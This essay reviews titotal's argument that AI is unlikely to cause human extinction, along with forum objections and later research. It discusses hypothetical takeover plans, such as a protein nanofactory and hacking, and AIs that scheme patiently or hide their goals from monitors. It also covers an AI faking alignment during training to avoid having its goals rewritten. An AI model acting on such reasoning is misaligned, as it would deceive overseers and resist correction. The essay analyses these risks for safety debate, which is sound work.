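# titotal's bullseye framework: an argument that AI is unlikely to cause human extinction

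## The essay and its two targets

*The bullseye framework: My case against AI doom* is an essay that the pseudonymous writer titotal posted in May 2023 on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, two websites whose members have long debated whether artificial intelligence could wipe out humanity. titotal thinks it probably will not. The essay concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do roughly all the mental work that people can, and existential risk (x-risk), which here means the killing or enslavement of all humanity. Its central claim is that developers will probably produce AGIs that do not want to destroy humanity before they produce any that could.

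titotal has a PhD, works as a computational physicist, and had already written a string of posts picking at separate parts of the case for doom. The essay joins seven of them up. Its six numbered points hold that early AGI will be full of bugs; that even a superintelligence cannot compute everything a takeover would require; that competition between AIs would push some of them into attacking too early; that the best AGI may turn out to be a confederation of specialist programs; that training does not favour an AI which pursues one fixed goal to the utmost; and that simple constraints on an AI's goals go a long way. Grilo (2024), in *titotal on AI risk scepticism*, later ranked seven of titotal's posts by usefulness and put this one fourth, as a good overview of the rest.

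titotal claims confidence only where the argument touches computational physics, asks not to be taken for an expert on machine learning, and expects some of the points to be wrong. Nor is this a claim that AI is harmless. titotal allows that a great deal of death and destruction may lie on the way to safety, and considers malevolent people with AI a bigger threat than AI acting on its own account. When a LessWrong reader objected that the essay leaves the core of the problem standing, titotal agreed that it mostly takes aim at "imminent certain doom" and that the longer run is much harder to predict.

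The essay went up on LessWrong a day before a prize contest on the same subject closed to entries on 31 May. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, wanted essays that might change its mind about AI. *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft and Favaloro, 2023) offered $225,000 for work on the odds of AGI by 2043, or the odds of an existential catastrophe through loss of control if AGI arrives by 2070. The judges' estimates for the catastrophe ranged from about 5% to about 50%, which gives some idea of the opinion titotal was writing against.

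It is unclear whether titotal entered the contest. The essay does not mention it, and *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, the EA Forum's index of related posts, does not list the essay. But entrants applied through a private form and did not have to post publicly, so titotal could still have entered. *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) lists six winners out of 135 submissions, and titotal's essay is not one of them. Another sceptical essay, which argued that deceptive alignment is less than 1% likely by default, won $37,500.

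### From one bullseye to two

The argument titotal sets out to answer starts with a possibility space, the set of all AGIs that anyone could build, and combines it with two ideas. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a brilliant machine need not care about anything people care about. Instrumental convergence holds that agents with very different goals will seek some of the same means, such as resources and survival. A stronger and much disputed version adds that they will pursue these means to the point of disempowering humanity. Together, these ideas suggest that far more possible AGIs would want us dead than would not. In the argument's central metaphor, safe AGIs are a tiny bullseye on an enormous board, and a dart thrown blind will miss it.

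titotal's first reply is that nobody throws blind. Developers build AGIs on purpose and discard the ones that behave badly: an AI whose values amounted to screaming profanities at everyone would not last long in development. So even if the work starts far from the bullseye, there is steady pressure towards it. This seems right as far as it goes. "Most possible AGIs" is not even a well-defined quantity until someone says how to weight the possibilities, and the weighting that matters is whatever engineers and training actually produce. It does not finish the argument, though, and titotal knows it. A pessimist will answer that the pressure is real but too weak, because an AI might deceive its developers or because their incentives are bad, and the dart curves towards the centre and still misses.

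titotal complains that the discussion often stops there, when extinction also requires that the AI can win. The second board therefore covers the same set of AGIs, but its bullseye is the ability to conquer the entire planet. Most of this board is harmless too. titotal points out that the world's eight billion humans are general intelligences incapable of world domination, and adds that even a very smart AGI might fail if its makers keep it locked in a box or other AGIs hunt it down.

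The two sides swap roles on the capability target. The pessimist expects development to carry AI from the outskirts to the centre, while titotal says that moving toward the centre does not guarantee reaching it. The hope is that AI hits "does not want to kill or enslave all humans" before it hits "can conquer the planet".

Titotal calls an AI "x-risk motivated" if it wants to kill or enslave humanity, and "x-risk capable" if it is able to defeat all of humanity when it tries. An AGI can have both properties, either one alone, or neither, which gives four kinds of AGI.

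| | Has no wish to kill or enslave humanity | Wants to kill or enslave humanity |
|---|---|---|
| **Would lose to humanity** | Flawed tool | Warning shot |
| **Could defeat humanity** | Friendly superman | Human extinction |

A flawed tool can harm people through accident or misuse, but it cannot harm everyone. A friendly superman could do near-miraculous things, and might misunderstand a request without ending the world. The warning-shot cell contains AIs that plot a takeover but cannot carry it out. If one attacks and fails, titotal expects the failure to alert people and make the next attempt harder. titotal does not believe AGI will ever reach the extinction cell, and expects it to stay in the flawed-tool and warning-shot cells for a very long time.

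### Why the odds do not multiply

titotal warns against estimating the extinction cell by multiplying the chance that an AGI is hostile by the chance that it is capable, because the two may be correlated. Weak AIs, for instance, may be less likely to want a takeover because they can see they would lose.

A made-up example shows how much that matters. Of 1,000 AGIs, 100 could defeat humanity and 150 want to. Multiplying 10% by 15% puts 15 of them in the extinction cell. But suppose the weak AGIs mostly recognise that they have no chance, so only 90 of the 900 weak ones are hostile, compared with 60 of the 100 strong ones. The totals are unchanged, but the extinction cell now holds 60 AGIs instead of 15.

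| How motive and capability relate | Flawed tool | Warning shot | Friendly superman | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 765 | 135 | 85 | 15 |
| Weak AGIs see they would lose | 810 | 90 | 40 | 60 |
| Strong AGIs come after safety work has paid off | 755 | 145 | 95 | 5 |

With these totals, the extinction cell could hold anything from zero to 100, and knowing the two separate odds more precisely would not narrow that range. The correlation could favour titotal's argument, as in the bottom row. But the correlation titotal mentions works against the argument, because it raises the number in the extinction cell and lowers the number in the warning-shot cell, which holds the cases humanity is supposed to learn from.

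There is a related trouble with titotal's premise that *almost all* AGIs will be incapable of taking over. One exception could be enough. What protects humanity in the essay is the order in which things happen, and titotal's conclusion spells that order out in four steps:

1. AGI is unlikely to be able to conquer the world, at least any time soon, because the task is hard, the AI will have flaws, and premature attacks will tip people off.
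2. Making an AI that does not want to kill or enslave everyone is much easier than making one that is safe in general, and may come about through selection during development, through simple constraints, or because the AGI is a loose assembly of specialised parts.
3. So AI will probably reach the "non-omnicidal" target before the "capable of omnicide" target.
4. Once non-omnicidal AGI exists, people can use it to defend against hostile AGIs and malevolent humans, and to stop later AGIs from turning omnicidal.

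Step 3 doesn't strictly follow from steps 1 and 2, because a problem's difficulty doesn't by itself determine when it will be solved. A hard problem with a trillion dollars behind it can be solved before an easy one that few people work on, and titotal doesn't estimate how fast AI is moving towards either bullseye. The argument then depends on step 4 for the long run. Without it, hitting the values target first would not determine what happens with later AGIs.

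### Are the two boards really alike?

Much of the framework's force comes from the symmetry between its two targets. If assuming that AI will miss the values target by default is a fallacy, then assuming that it will hit the capability target by default looks like the same fallacy. titotal concedes that an "intelligence explosion" is more plausible than a "values explosion" and that the two bullseyes may differ greatly in size. Two LessWrong commenters thought the comparison had a more fundamental problem than these differences.

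Max H, whose own essay for the Open Philanthropy contest argued that AGI is likely to go badly without a change of course, replied that AIs converge on capabilities but not on values. Being more capable helps an AI achieve almost any goal, so AIs with different goals are all pulled towards the centre of the capability board, while nothing similar pulls them towards the same values. Max H concluded that the extinction cell is the more likely outcome regardless of how big each category is.

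The first half of that objection is good, but the conclusion is too strong. A pull towards greater capability doesn't establish when, or whether, an AI will be able to beat eight billion people who can switch it off. Values do face a common pull, since no developer wants a product that kills its customers. (Another commenter asked how dangerous converging capabilities would be if people could still correct the AI's goals, since it might then just be a very capable servant.) Max H does establish that the two pulls differ in kind. The pull on capability comes from the developers and from any goal the AI might have, while the pull on values comes only from the developers and works only as well as they can tell what the AI's values are.

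brunoparga objected to the geometry. Capabilities come with a natural order: someone who can lift 100 kg can also lift 80 kg. Goals have no such order. Filling the universe with paperclips is a bad goal because humans judge it so, and nothing in the goal itself places it further from the centre than a nicer one.

brunoparga's point weakens the bullseye image more than the argument about which target is hit first. titotal's argument needs only two yes-or-no questions, whether an AI wants to destroy humanity and whether it could, and those make sense without any ordering of goals. Capabilities are also hard to order once more than one skill is involved. The chess program Stockfish crushed the ChatGPT of 2023 at chess but could not write a sentence. Still, brunoparga's point implies a difference between the two targets that the bullseyes obscure. Progress in capability accumulates, so once developers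 know how to build an AI that could conquer the planet, they are unlikely to forget. Values do not accumulate in the same way, because each new system has to hit the target again and could later drift off it. This makes it slightly odd to ask which target is hit first.

The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne divide up the problem differently from titotal. They start from a two-premise argument for doom: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives only if at least one premise is false, and they find four ways that could happen. Scientific obstacles could keep AI from becoming extremely powerful, or people could ban the research. If AI does become extremely powerful, its goals might not lead it to destroy humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable the systems whose goals would. They treat these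 four possibilities as layers of Swiss cheese, each with holes, and humanity survives as long as one layer holds.

titotal's values target matches their layer about goals. The capability target is harder to place, because titotal asks whether an AI could defeat humanity as humanity then stands, with whatever monitoring and defences it has by that time. That mixes scientific obstacles with detection, and the essay brings in a ban as one possible result of warning shots. The four layers also expose how much titotal's case depends on timing. For Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne a survival story has to last into the far future. "Not capable any time soon" does not qualify on its own; it is a delay, useful only if another layer is ready when it runs out.

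The chance that every layer fails also depends on whether the failures are correlated. If each of four independent layers has a 50% chance of failing, all four fail about 6% of the time, and at 80% each the figure is 41%. But if one cause can defeat several layers at once, such as an AI good enough at deception to fool both its trainers and its monitors, the chance that all four fail is higher than the product of their individual chances.

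### The optimizer's curse

The 2023 essay set aside the question of why estimates of AI doom are so high on the forums where it appeared. titotal suspected founder effects, meaning that the people who started these communities were already worried about AI and passed the worry on. In June 2026, titotal returned to the question with a statistical model.

The model is based on the optimizer's curse. If someone ranks many uncertain estimates, the top one is probably there partly because it is an overestimate. In titotal's toy example, threat A has a true 0.25% chance of ending humanity and threat B has a 1% chance. An evaluator estimates A at 2% and B at 1.1%. A then looks like the bigger danger, but its estimate is eight times too high.

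In the full model, titotal simulates an evaluator assessing 100 possible threats. The threats' true probabilities follow a power law with a minimum of one in ten million, and the density falls by a factor of 100 for each tenfold increase in probability. The evaluator's estimate for each threat is its true probability multiplied by a random error, which is within a factor of 100 in either direction about 68% of the time. titotal bases that spread on how widely forecasters disagree. Over several thousand runs, the evaluator overestimates the top-ranked threat by a median factor of more than 50,000. A threat that appears to have a 1 in 100 chance typically has a true probability closer to 1 in a million.

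The largest overestimate among 100 random errors is usually about two and a half standard deviations above the middle. One standard deviation here is two orders of magnitude, so the largest overestimate is about five orders of magnitude, or a factor of 100,000. The true threat levels mostly differ by far less than that, so the ranking largely reflects the errors. The same calculation gives a factor of about 1,000 for ten threats, which matches titotal's simulation.

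In another version, titotal splits the list into 50 well-grounded threats, whose risk estimates are off by about a factor of ten, and 50 speculative ones, whose estimates keep the original errors. The top speculative threat then typically looks 175 times more dangerous than the top grounded one, although the grounded one is actually four times more dangerous. titotal compares this with the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that AI poses about 100 times the existential risk of nuclear war.

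titotal is open about how fragile all this is. The true overestimate could be orders of magnitude higher or lower than 50,000, and with a short list, small errors, a friendlier power law and evaluators who lean strongly against doom, it can vanish altogether. The model also leaves out correlated errors, which would probably weaken the curse. And it predicts a different winner on nearly every run, whereas real rankings keep putting AI, nuclear war and engineered pandemics near the top. titotal's explanation is that the people doing the ranking influence one another. Perhaps so, but agreement is also what one would expect if those threats really were the worst, and the model cannot tell the two apart.

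The curse also bears on the bullseyes only indirectly. It is a reason to distrust a high number that came out of a ranking, whatever the threat, but it doesn't help predict which target AI will hit first. Nor does it answer someone who thinks AI is dangerous because of a specific argument about training or goals. titotal expects that if the model is wrong, the power law is the most likely reason, and sees no easy way to check it because there are no data on how often humanity goes extinct.

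## Could an early AGI defeat humanity? Arguments from software, people and physics

The essay first argues that defeating humanity would be hard because humans start with all the resources, can wage war without computers or even electricity, and can delete an AI they suspect at any time before it openly rebels. RobertM, a LessWrong commenter, thought this overestimated humanity because a long loss of electricity could plausibly kill a double-digit percentage of people, and the response to Covid reflected poorly on how societies handle serious threats.

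### Every mind has bugs

titotal's argument from bugs is an analogy. If something is true of all complex software, and also of all humans and animals, then people should assume it of AGI too, and anyone who denies it had better have a good reason. Having mental flaws is true of both. The rule only sets a default, and titotal supplies a counterexample to it: every program and every animal so far has also had the property of not being an AGI.

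Where the flaws end up matters more. Training removes flaws that hurt performance at the task and leaves the rest. Bobby Fischer, the chess champion, was an insane conspiracy theorist, but titotal says this didn't hurt his chess. Likewise, an AGI built for office work could excel at it while being hopeless at conquering a planet.

An early AGI also could not count on fixing its own flaws, because the reasoning it would use to fix them is flawed too. titotal imagines an AI that uses Bayes' rule to update its beliefs as evidence comes in, but starts out almost 100% certain that the earth is flat. A photograph from orbit fits "the earth is round" little better than it fits "the earth is flat and someone faked the photograph", so the AI keeps its belief and concludes that the photograph was faked.

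RobertM replied that an AI doesn't need to be perfect, only better than us in certain ways. This weakens titotal's argument considerably. The people defending the planet have flaws too, so the existence of flaws alone favours neither side. titotal's argument needs the AI's flaws to be worse than ours in the abilities a takeover would require.

On the EA Forum, a reader named Erich doubted that they would be. He expected companies to want AIs that can plan strategy, get people to do things, handle cybersecurity, invent technologies and run large organisations. He argued that running a multinational has far more in common with taking control of humanity than playing chess has with holding sane political beliefs. Another reader answered that humans train in all these skills too, and nobody is a top specialist in every one. Erich replied that AI doesn't progress like a person who gets better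 at one or two things a year, since GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3 in almost every area. The other reader compared this to a child growing from ten to twenty, after which adults still specialise, but agreed that an unspecialised AI might one day surpass every human expert. This reader's main doubt was that a single AI would also surpass every other AI. That may be so, but it is a different safeguard, which relies on rival AIs getting in the way and has little to do with bugs.

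In the comments on titotal's original post on bugs, a reader argued that an AI trained across many domains would learn its own weak spots and avoid plans that depend on them. titotal replied that an AI could read every backflipping manual in existence and still fall over on its first try in a robot body. The reader said the AI would then avoid backflips, or get somebody to train it without raising suspicion. titotal answered that it couldn't avoid every unpracticed task, because nobody has a training set for running a secret worldwide conspiracy, so it would have to take a chance at some point. By the end, they had narrowed the disagreement to how long an AI could wait and improve before a stronger rival appeared.

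The comparison with people also has a weakness. titotal's examples of harmless general intelligences are eight billion humans, but Viliam, another LessWrong commenter, argued that a machine could have human strengths without human limits. It could think, communicate and act in the world as we do, without getting tired or distracted. Viliam admitted that this sounds like picking whichever half of the comparison suits the pessimist, and instead gave the example of a hundred people with IQs of 200, thinking a hundred times faster than normal, perfectly loyal to their leader and willing to die for the cause. Human dictators have taken over countries with much less. Vladimir Nesov thought that even some ordinary individuals would already be capable of world domination if they had an AI's ability to think dozens of times faster, learn in parallel and turn wealth into a population of researchers.

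titotal answered a similar argument by saying that intelligence needs time to pay off. A gorilla beats Einstein in a cage match. If the Neanderthals had controlled the whole planet and known what was coming, our ancestors' brains wouldn't have counted for much. The trouble is that speed and copying are ways of getting more time. An AI that thinks a hundred times faster fits a century of thought into a year. It doesn't fit in a century of experiments, though, and titotal's stronger argument is about experiments.

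### Gravity through a webcam

Physics is titotal's own field. In April 2023 titotal wrote a detailed rebuttal of a claim by Eliezer Yudkowsky, probably the best-known advocate of the view that AI will kill everyone. Yudkowsky had written that a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame.

titotal grants that the first few frames would teach it a lot. It could work out that there are objects, that they exist in three dimensions, and that this one is accelerating. After that, each new frame adds less, and no number of frames would show that masses attract each other. Take two apples of 0.1 kg, half a metre apart. The pull between them is two or three trillionths of a newton, and a gentle breeze pushes several billion times harder. Left alone in a vacuum for ten seconds, each apple would move about a billionth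 of a metre. (titotal's figure is roughly a tenth of that, apparently because the calculation forgets to divide by the apple's mass. The point survives.) All the webcam records is two apples of slightly different mass falling at the same rate, and not towards each other, which looks like evidence *against* attraction.

Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between two objects in a laboratory, but he needed a 160 kg ball, a torsion balance and a cage to keep out the wind. An AI with only the webcam would have to suppose that the apple is being pulled by an unseen object about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in view. "The ground pulls on things" is a much simpler theory. titotal also reveals that the apple and grass pictured in the post are computer graphics, made with software that contains no law of gravitation.

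One reader objected that titotal was treating the superintelligence like a clever human solving a physics problem. The reader argued that an ideal reasoner with enormous computing power would rank theories by the length of their descriptions, shortest first. The laws of physics might take less than a kilobyte to write down, and a photograph can hold megabytes. But such a reasoner would also have to infer the camera, the planet and the apples, which take much longer to describe than gravity.

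titotal concedes that no real AGI would be so starved of information, and that one with internet access could look up relativity on Wikipedia. What carries over is the modest lesson that a large amount of data is no help if it is the wrong data.

### The price of a good approximation

Using the laws of physics is also much harder than knowing them. titotal's example is the band gap, a range of energies that electrons in a material cannot have. It determines the colour of an LED and which light a solar cell absorbs. Could an AI calculate the band gap of any crystal to within 1% from its structure and chemical makeup?

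In principle, the Schrödinger equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics, contains the answer. But every electron interacts with every other, so nobody can deal with them one at a time. If space is divided into 10 points along each dimension, a single electron has 1,000 possible positions, and two electrons have a million joint positions. With *N* electrons and *K* points per dimension, the description needs about *K*³ᴺ numbers. For salt, which has 28 electrons, just writing down the state on the same grid would take about 10⁸⁴ numbers, more than the number of atoms in the universe.

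Physicists therefore solve easier equations and accept some error. titotal compares a cheap method called LDA, whose cost grows with the cube of the number of electrons, with a better one called GW, whose cost grows with the fourth power. Suppose that LDA takes one minute for 100 electrons on a supercomputer:

| Electrons | LDA | GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | Over 1.5 hours |
| 1,000 | About 16 hours | About 2 years |
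| 10,000 | About 2 years | About 19,000 years |

LDA often gets the band gap wrong by a factor of two or more. GW is much better, but in the 2006 comparison titotal uses, even the full version is off by 7% for calcium oxide, 8% for diamond and 11% for zinc oxide. No method titotal knew of in 2023 could guarantee an answer within 1% for an arbitrary material, however long the computer ran.

The obvious objection is AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Simulating a protein as it folds also takes an enormous amount of computation, but AlphaFold avoided the simulation by learning from known structures. Grilo similarly remarks that the band gap argument doesn't rule out efficient heuristics. titotal replied that AlphaFold only proved that the limit for protein folding was higher than people had thought, and that its accuracy is more like 90% than 99.9%. Another reader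 noted that AlphaFold relies on patterns in proteins that evolved, so it might do worse on artificial ones.

titotal is surely right that mathematics sets a limit somewhere. But nobody knows where it lies, and the argument only works if it lies below what a takeover requires. RobertM's objection applies here as well, since useful plans rarely need exact solutions. Magnus Carlsen doesn't play mathematically perfect chess, as another reader observed, and he still wins.

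### A nanofactory in a beaker

To connect this with human extinction, titotal considers a plan that Yudkowsky has described as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do. In this plan, the AI emails DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins to order, and persuades an unsuspecting person to mix the proteins in a beaker. They assemble into a tiny factory, which builds better machinery, which builds microscopic weapons that spread around the world and kill everyone at the same moment.

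titotal goes through it step by step and asks whether an AI could do each one within the first few tries, with almost no experimenting. (titotal calls a step that fails this test "incomputable", which is looser than the way computer scientists use the word, as one reader complained.) Fooling the lab passes. Designing proteins that form a working factory probably fails, because predicting how a structure interacts with everything around it is much harder than predicting its shape. titotal lets the next stage of machinery through, since mistakes there would cost the AI little. A weapon that works on every human body probably fails, and so does coordinating it across the whole planet. titotal puts the odds that at least one step is incomputable above 99%.

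These are guesses, as titotal says, and several fall outside computational physics. In September 2023 titotal followed up with a post on diamondoid mechanosynthesis, a proposed way of building complex structures by positioning reactive molecules one at a time. Researchers pursuing it since the early 2000s produced some promising designs on paper, but their experiments failed because they couldn't reliably image the diamond surface. Titotal judged nanofactories based on this method to be many decades away at the current pace.

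The argument is most useful when it considers an AI that does have to experiment. If the proteins in the beaker do nothing, the AI needs a laboratory to find out why, which requires property, staff and a good cover story. All of that takes months or years, during which the AI could have bad luck or people could notice what it is doing. titotal suggests watching for AI experiments as a safety measure, which seems sensible whether or not the rest of the argument holds.

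titotal says that the analysis, which covers only one plan, doesn't show that world domination is impossible, and doubts that a real AI would choose this route. Elsewhere titotal called it orders of magnitude more likely that an AI would build up wealth through a company or small country that believed itself in charge, and then use its research budget. But titotal expects an early AGI to fail at that too. Another reader worried about a war in which armies had already handed AI the drones and the factories, leaving it far less to work out.

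Commenters disagreed about whether anyone's fear of doom depends on an AI's plan working the first time. One thought it didn't, and another pointed to Yudkowsky's prediction that everyone on Earth would die shortly after somebody built a too-powerful AI. Titotal's argument seriously weakens that prediction. It is much less effective against a slow takeover, because an AI whose job is to run laboratories can do many experiments openly.

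### Specialists and generalists

titotal's remaining capability argument is about engineering and money. The world's best triathlete would lose a relay against a team made up of the best swimmer, the best cyclist and the best runner, because training for three sports means compromising on each. titotal thinks AI may go the same way. The ChatGPT of 2023 could hardly get through a chess game without an illegal move, but anyone could make it superhuman by passing the moves to Stockfish. Why spend a fortune teaching one network to do everything when existing specialists are better and cheaper?

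The winning design would then be a confederation in which a manager program hands out work to specialists. The manager needn't be brilliant, just as the manager of a team of scientists needn't be the best scientist, and humans could replace a rebellious manager without losing much. The specialists could do little harm on their own initiative. For example, a malevolent Stockfish trying to escape could output only chess moves.

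The essay's first success story follows from this argument. AI eventually beats humans at every task, but a different AI does so each time, until the world has hundreds of thousands of superhuman specialists. The first AGI is a manager that matches requests to these specialists, and nobody bothers to fund a single human-style mind. Asked for a Renaissance-style painting of a particular park, the manager sends out a camera drone with an AI skilled at photography, passes the picture to an image generator, and has a robot paint the result. It never wakes up and starts plotting, though everyone fears it will. People still die because AIs misunderstand commands or are misused, but governments regulate strictly and safe AIs help secure the next generation.

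The story doesn't establish why this architecture wouldn't lend itself to scheming, which is what a pessimist would most want explained. titotal says that it doesn't "for some reason" and suggests several, such as the parts not being general enough, or developers deleting schemers because scheming wastes computing power. titotal doesn't claim that the story is likely, only that it is far likelier than an accidental AI apocalypse.

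Jonas Hallgren objected on LessWrong by citing the "bitter lesson" of AI research, that general methods with more computing power tend to beat hand-crafted expertise. An AGI could store a chess module and call it up when needed, so a single agent could contain the division of labour. RobertM accepted that a superintelligence would use specialised algorithms, but thought it would be smart enough to invent them, as humans invented chess programs. The existence of good tools is not evidence of how clever their user is. In a post on specialisation, titotal raises a similar worry that developers might let the manager modify its specialists and build new ones, and that it could then acquire the skills to improve itself.

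titotal was right that AIs would work in teams. *Orchestrating Intelligence* describes major technology companies deploying systems in which AI models direct specialised agents, in some cases at half the computing cost. Sakana AI's *Trinity* (2026) is an evolved coordinator for a diverse team of AIs, and Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, expect deep intellectual breakthroughs to come from diverse groups of agents working together and not from a lone superintelligence.

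Whether this makes anyone safer depends on what the team consists of. titotal's confederation is reassuring because its parts are narrow. But Sakana AI presents its coordinator as an alternative to merging models, which is often impractical because the top-performing models are closed-source. This suggests a team of powerful general models. Such a team would have the efficiency of titotal's relay team, but its members would also be competent outside their specialties. If they cooperate, the team might even be more dangerous than one of its members alone.

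### Theorems, ciphers and laboratories

General models are now much more capable than when they made illegal chess moves. In 2026 they proved major theorems and found cryptographic weaknesses. These results fit Erich's expectation of broad improvement better than they fit the triathlon analogy.

How relevant these theorems are to conquering the planet depends on how an AI discovers its mistakes. In mathematics, it can write a proof in a formal language and have a computer check every line. It can fail a million times in private, using only some electricity, and needs only one attempt that passes. To test a protein machine, somebody has to make it and see what happens, which takes time and materials and may leave a trail. The theorems are therefore weak evidence about whether an AI could get a nanofactory right without experiments.

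Cryptography is a harder case for titotal's argument, because finding a flaw in a cipher is mathematics but exploiting it gives power over real computers. One of titotal's examples of an impossible task was guessing an employee's password on the first try, using only a week of chat messages. A reader asked why an AI would guess when it could exploit a bug in the system, and titotal agreed that hacking was the smarter method. That reply matters more now. A takeover carried out mostly through computers might have few steps that need a laboratory, but the AI would still face billions of people who can live without computers.

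A record of AIs designing new materials or molecular machines that work at the first attempt would bear most directly on titotal's argument. One widely shared paper reported large productivity gains for materials scientists using AI, but in May 2025 titotal wrote about its retraction and called the paper possibly fraudulent. AlphaFold remains the best example either side brought to the debate, and titotal wrote in 2023 that scientists used it more to sift candidates and complement their experiments than to replace those experiments.

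### "Decades away at minimum"

titotal wrote in 2023 that AGI was probably "decades away at minimum", and added that this view might change as the technology did. One LessWrong reader thought this made an otherwise good series of posts sound less credible, and asked for a definition, since AGI in some weaker senses was already very close. Another wondered how titotal could be so sure when some of the field's most eminent researchers were not.

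*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, is near the opposite extreme. It forecasts that AI will surpass human coders, then human AI researchers, then everyone, within months in 2027, though with wide uncertainty. In June 2025 titotal published a long critique of its timeline models, described in the headline as "bad". Even if completely successful, such a critique would remove a reason to expect AGI soon without giving a reason to expect it late.

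"Decades at minimum" means no AGI before 2043. Some leaders of AI laboratories now talk about AGI arriving within a few years. General models are proving major theorems, so titotal's date looks hard to defend for any mental work that a computer can check, though it is easier to defend for work that depends on slow experiments. The arguments about bugs and experiments would still apply to an AGI that arrived next year, but titotal also counts on AI spending a very long time as a flawed tool, and much of that time may already have passed.

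## Would an AGI want to? Arguments from training, human behaviour and AI agents in use

The less time AI spends as a flawed tool, the more the risk depends on whether an AGI would want to destroy humanity. titotal is less sure of this half of the case than of the half about capability, but thinks people often set the bar for alignment much too high. Giving an AI all human values is very hard, since nobody can even define them, but avoiding extinction only requires "x-risk alignment", titotal's term for an AI sharing enough of our values not to want to kill or enslave us. Such an AI could still be rude, biased or bad at its job.

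Any AI that shares all our values is x-risk aligned, and so are many that don't, so x-risk alignment must be the larger target. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues similarly that AIs with alien motivations can still follow instructions safely on the inputs that matter.

How much larger the target is depends on how strong instrumental convergence is. An AI that isn't hostile to humanity still misses the target if it would wipe us out in pursuit of another goal. If nearly every goal would lead an AI to do this, as the strong version of the thesis claims, the larger target is still tiny. titotal replies that this only happens with a particular kind of AI.

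### The deletion valley

That kind is the fanatical maximiser, which pursues one fixed goal to the greatest possible extent. If its goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, it has to conquer the universe, because there is always more matter to turn into paperclips. An AI that wants to do a reasonably good job of making paperclips in a practical amount of time doesn't need to do that. titotal was surprised at how little Nick Bostrom did to justify assuming a maximiser in *Superintelligence*, his 2014 book on the dangers of AI.

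In an earlier post, *Why AGI systems will not be fanatical maximisers*, titotal bases the argument on how developers make AI. They make small changes to a system, keep the ones that score well and repeat, somewhat as evolution does, rather than writing its goals down. This kind of search settles on a nearby solution and usually misses a better one if reaching it means scoring worse first.

An AI might score slightly better by being slightly antisocial, perhaps by fudging its results. titotal pictures this as a nearby hill called "Mt Nefarious". Much further away is a far higher peak, where the AI has conquered the world and can do what it likes. Between them is the deletion valley, where an AI that turns openly destructive before it can win alarms people and they delete it. A plan for world domination is therefore a liability until it succeeds.

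Scheming also wastes computing power, as in titotal's success story, and even a small disadvantage compounds over many rounds of selection. If the ratio of schemers to honest AIs fell by 1% each round, it would fall by more than 99% in 500 rounds. But this argument only works if the extra thinking puts the AI at a disadvantage in training.

The weakness here is that people delete AIs for how they behave and can't see what the AIs want. An AI that wants to rule the world but realises it would lose can hold off and behave perfectly, so selection might favour patient AIs over friendly ones.

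The post also assumes that AI improves slowly and that world domination is difficult. These are conclusions of titotal's capability argument, so if that argument fails, the argument about motivation could fail too. If conquest turns out to be easy, the valley shrinks and an AI might skip it, at a time when safety depends most on the AI not wanting to take over.

titotal allows for exceptions, which Grilo lists. A military or government could train an AI for world domination. A fanatic, even a well-meaning one, could deliberately build a fanatical AI to serve a cause. Or a company could cover up its AI's misbehaviour to protect its profits. The company is arguably the most worrying case because it doesn't need anyone to want domination. The valley only exists if somebody is willing to delete a profitable product.

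### Would a fanatic let people rewrite it?

titotal's best reply to the patient schemer is the upgrade problem. Developers keep rewriting their AIs. For a fanatical maximiser this is an existential threat, because an AI with a new goal won't make the paperclips. It may rebel at once, even against terrible odds. An AI without a fixed goal simply doesn't care. So a fanatic can hide from its monitors, but it can't bide its time if the next upgrade will wipe out the thing it is waiting for.

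This assumes that the fanatic would defend its goal. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), a philosophy paper by Rhyss with Helena Ward and Jen Semler, argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require it to. Instrumental rationality means taking the necessary means to the goals one has. If an AI wants paperclips on Monday and drops that goal on Tuesday, it stops making paperclips, but it isn't neglecting a goal because it no longer has one that requires them.

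A reader of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* on LessWrong saw this as a debate over words. In the reader's view, we should fear AIs that want something the way Gandhi wanted to avoid murder, whether or not we call that a goal. Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him enjoy killing, because he cares now about the people he would kill later. The reader seems right about any AI that can foresee its goals being rewritten. Before the rewrite, an AI that wants paperclips still wants them, and stopping the rewrite is a way to get them.

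Whether or not Rhyss is right, titotal's argument gains something. If Rhyss is right, the upgrade problem doesn't expose fanatics, but people can correct them without a fight. If not, some fanatics will reveal themselves by fighting too early. The bad case is an AI that resists quietly by acting during training as though it already had the goal its developers want, so that they see no reason to change it.

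### Rules for a genie

Introductions to AI risk often compare an AI to a genie. Someone makes a kind-sounding wish, and the genie takes it to a horrible extreme. The person adds a rule against that particular horror, and the genie finds another. titotal points out that nobody has to stop at two rules. The argument in *Chaining the evil genie* runs as follows:

1. Every AGI will find some tasks too difficult.
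2. Each added constraint makes "subjugate humanity under these constraints" harder or less attractive.
3. Some very simple constraints are drastically effective, such as time limits, bounded goals and bans on killing.
4. So developers can keep adding constraints until subjugating humanity is beyond the AI's ability.

An AI might be told to make 1,000 paperclips by Friday without killing anyone. A strict enough maximiser might still want to be more certain that it has made 1,000, and ruling the world might help it guard them. But it would have to take over by Friday without killing anyone, when it could just count the paperclips again. The argument holds even if the AI would consider rebelling, as long as it couldn't succeed with the resources it has.

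All of this assumes that the AI has adopted the rules. Researchers distinguish outer alignment, which means specifying the right goal, from inner alignment, which means getting the AI to adopt it. titotal's post deals with outer alignment. Grilo ranked it as more useful than the bullseye essay, but only if AIs "robustly adopt the goals humans give them", and getting them to do that is most of the problem.

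In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys. It came to value the keys themselves, and in a place full of keys it collected them and ignored the chests. The rule it was given wasn't bad, but it learned a different one that had worked just as well in training.

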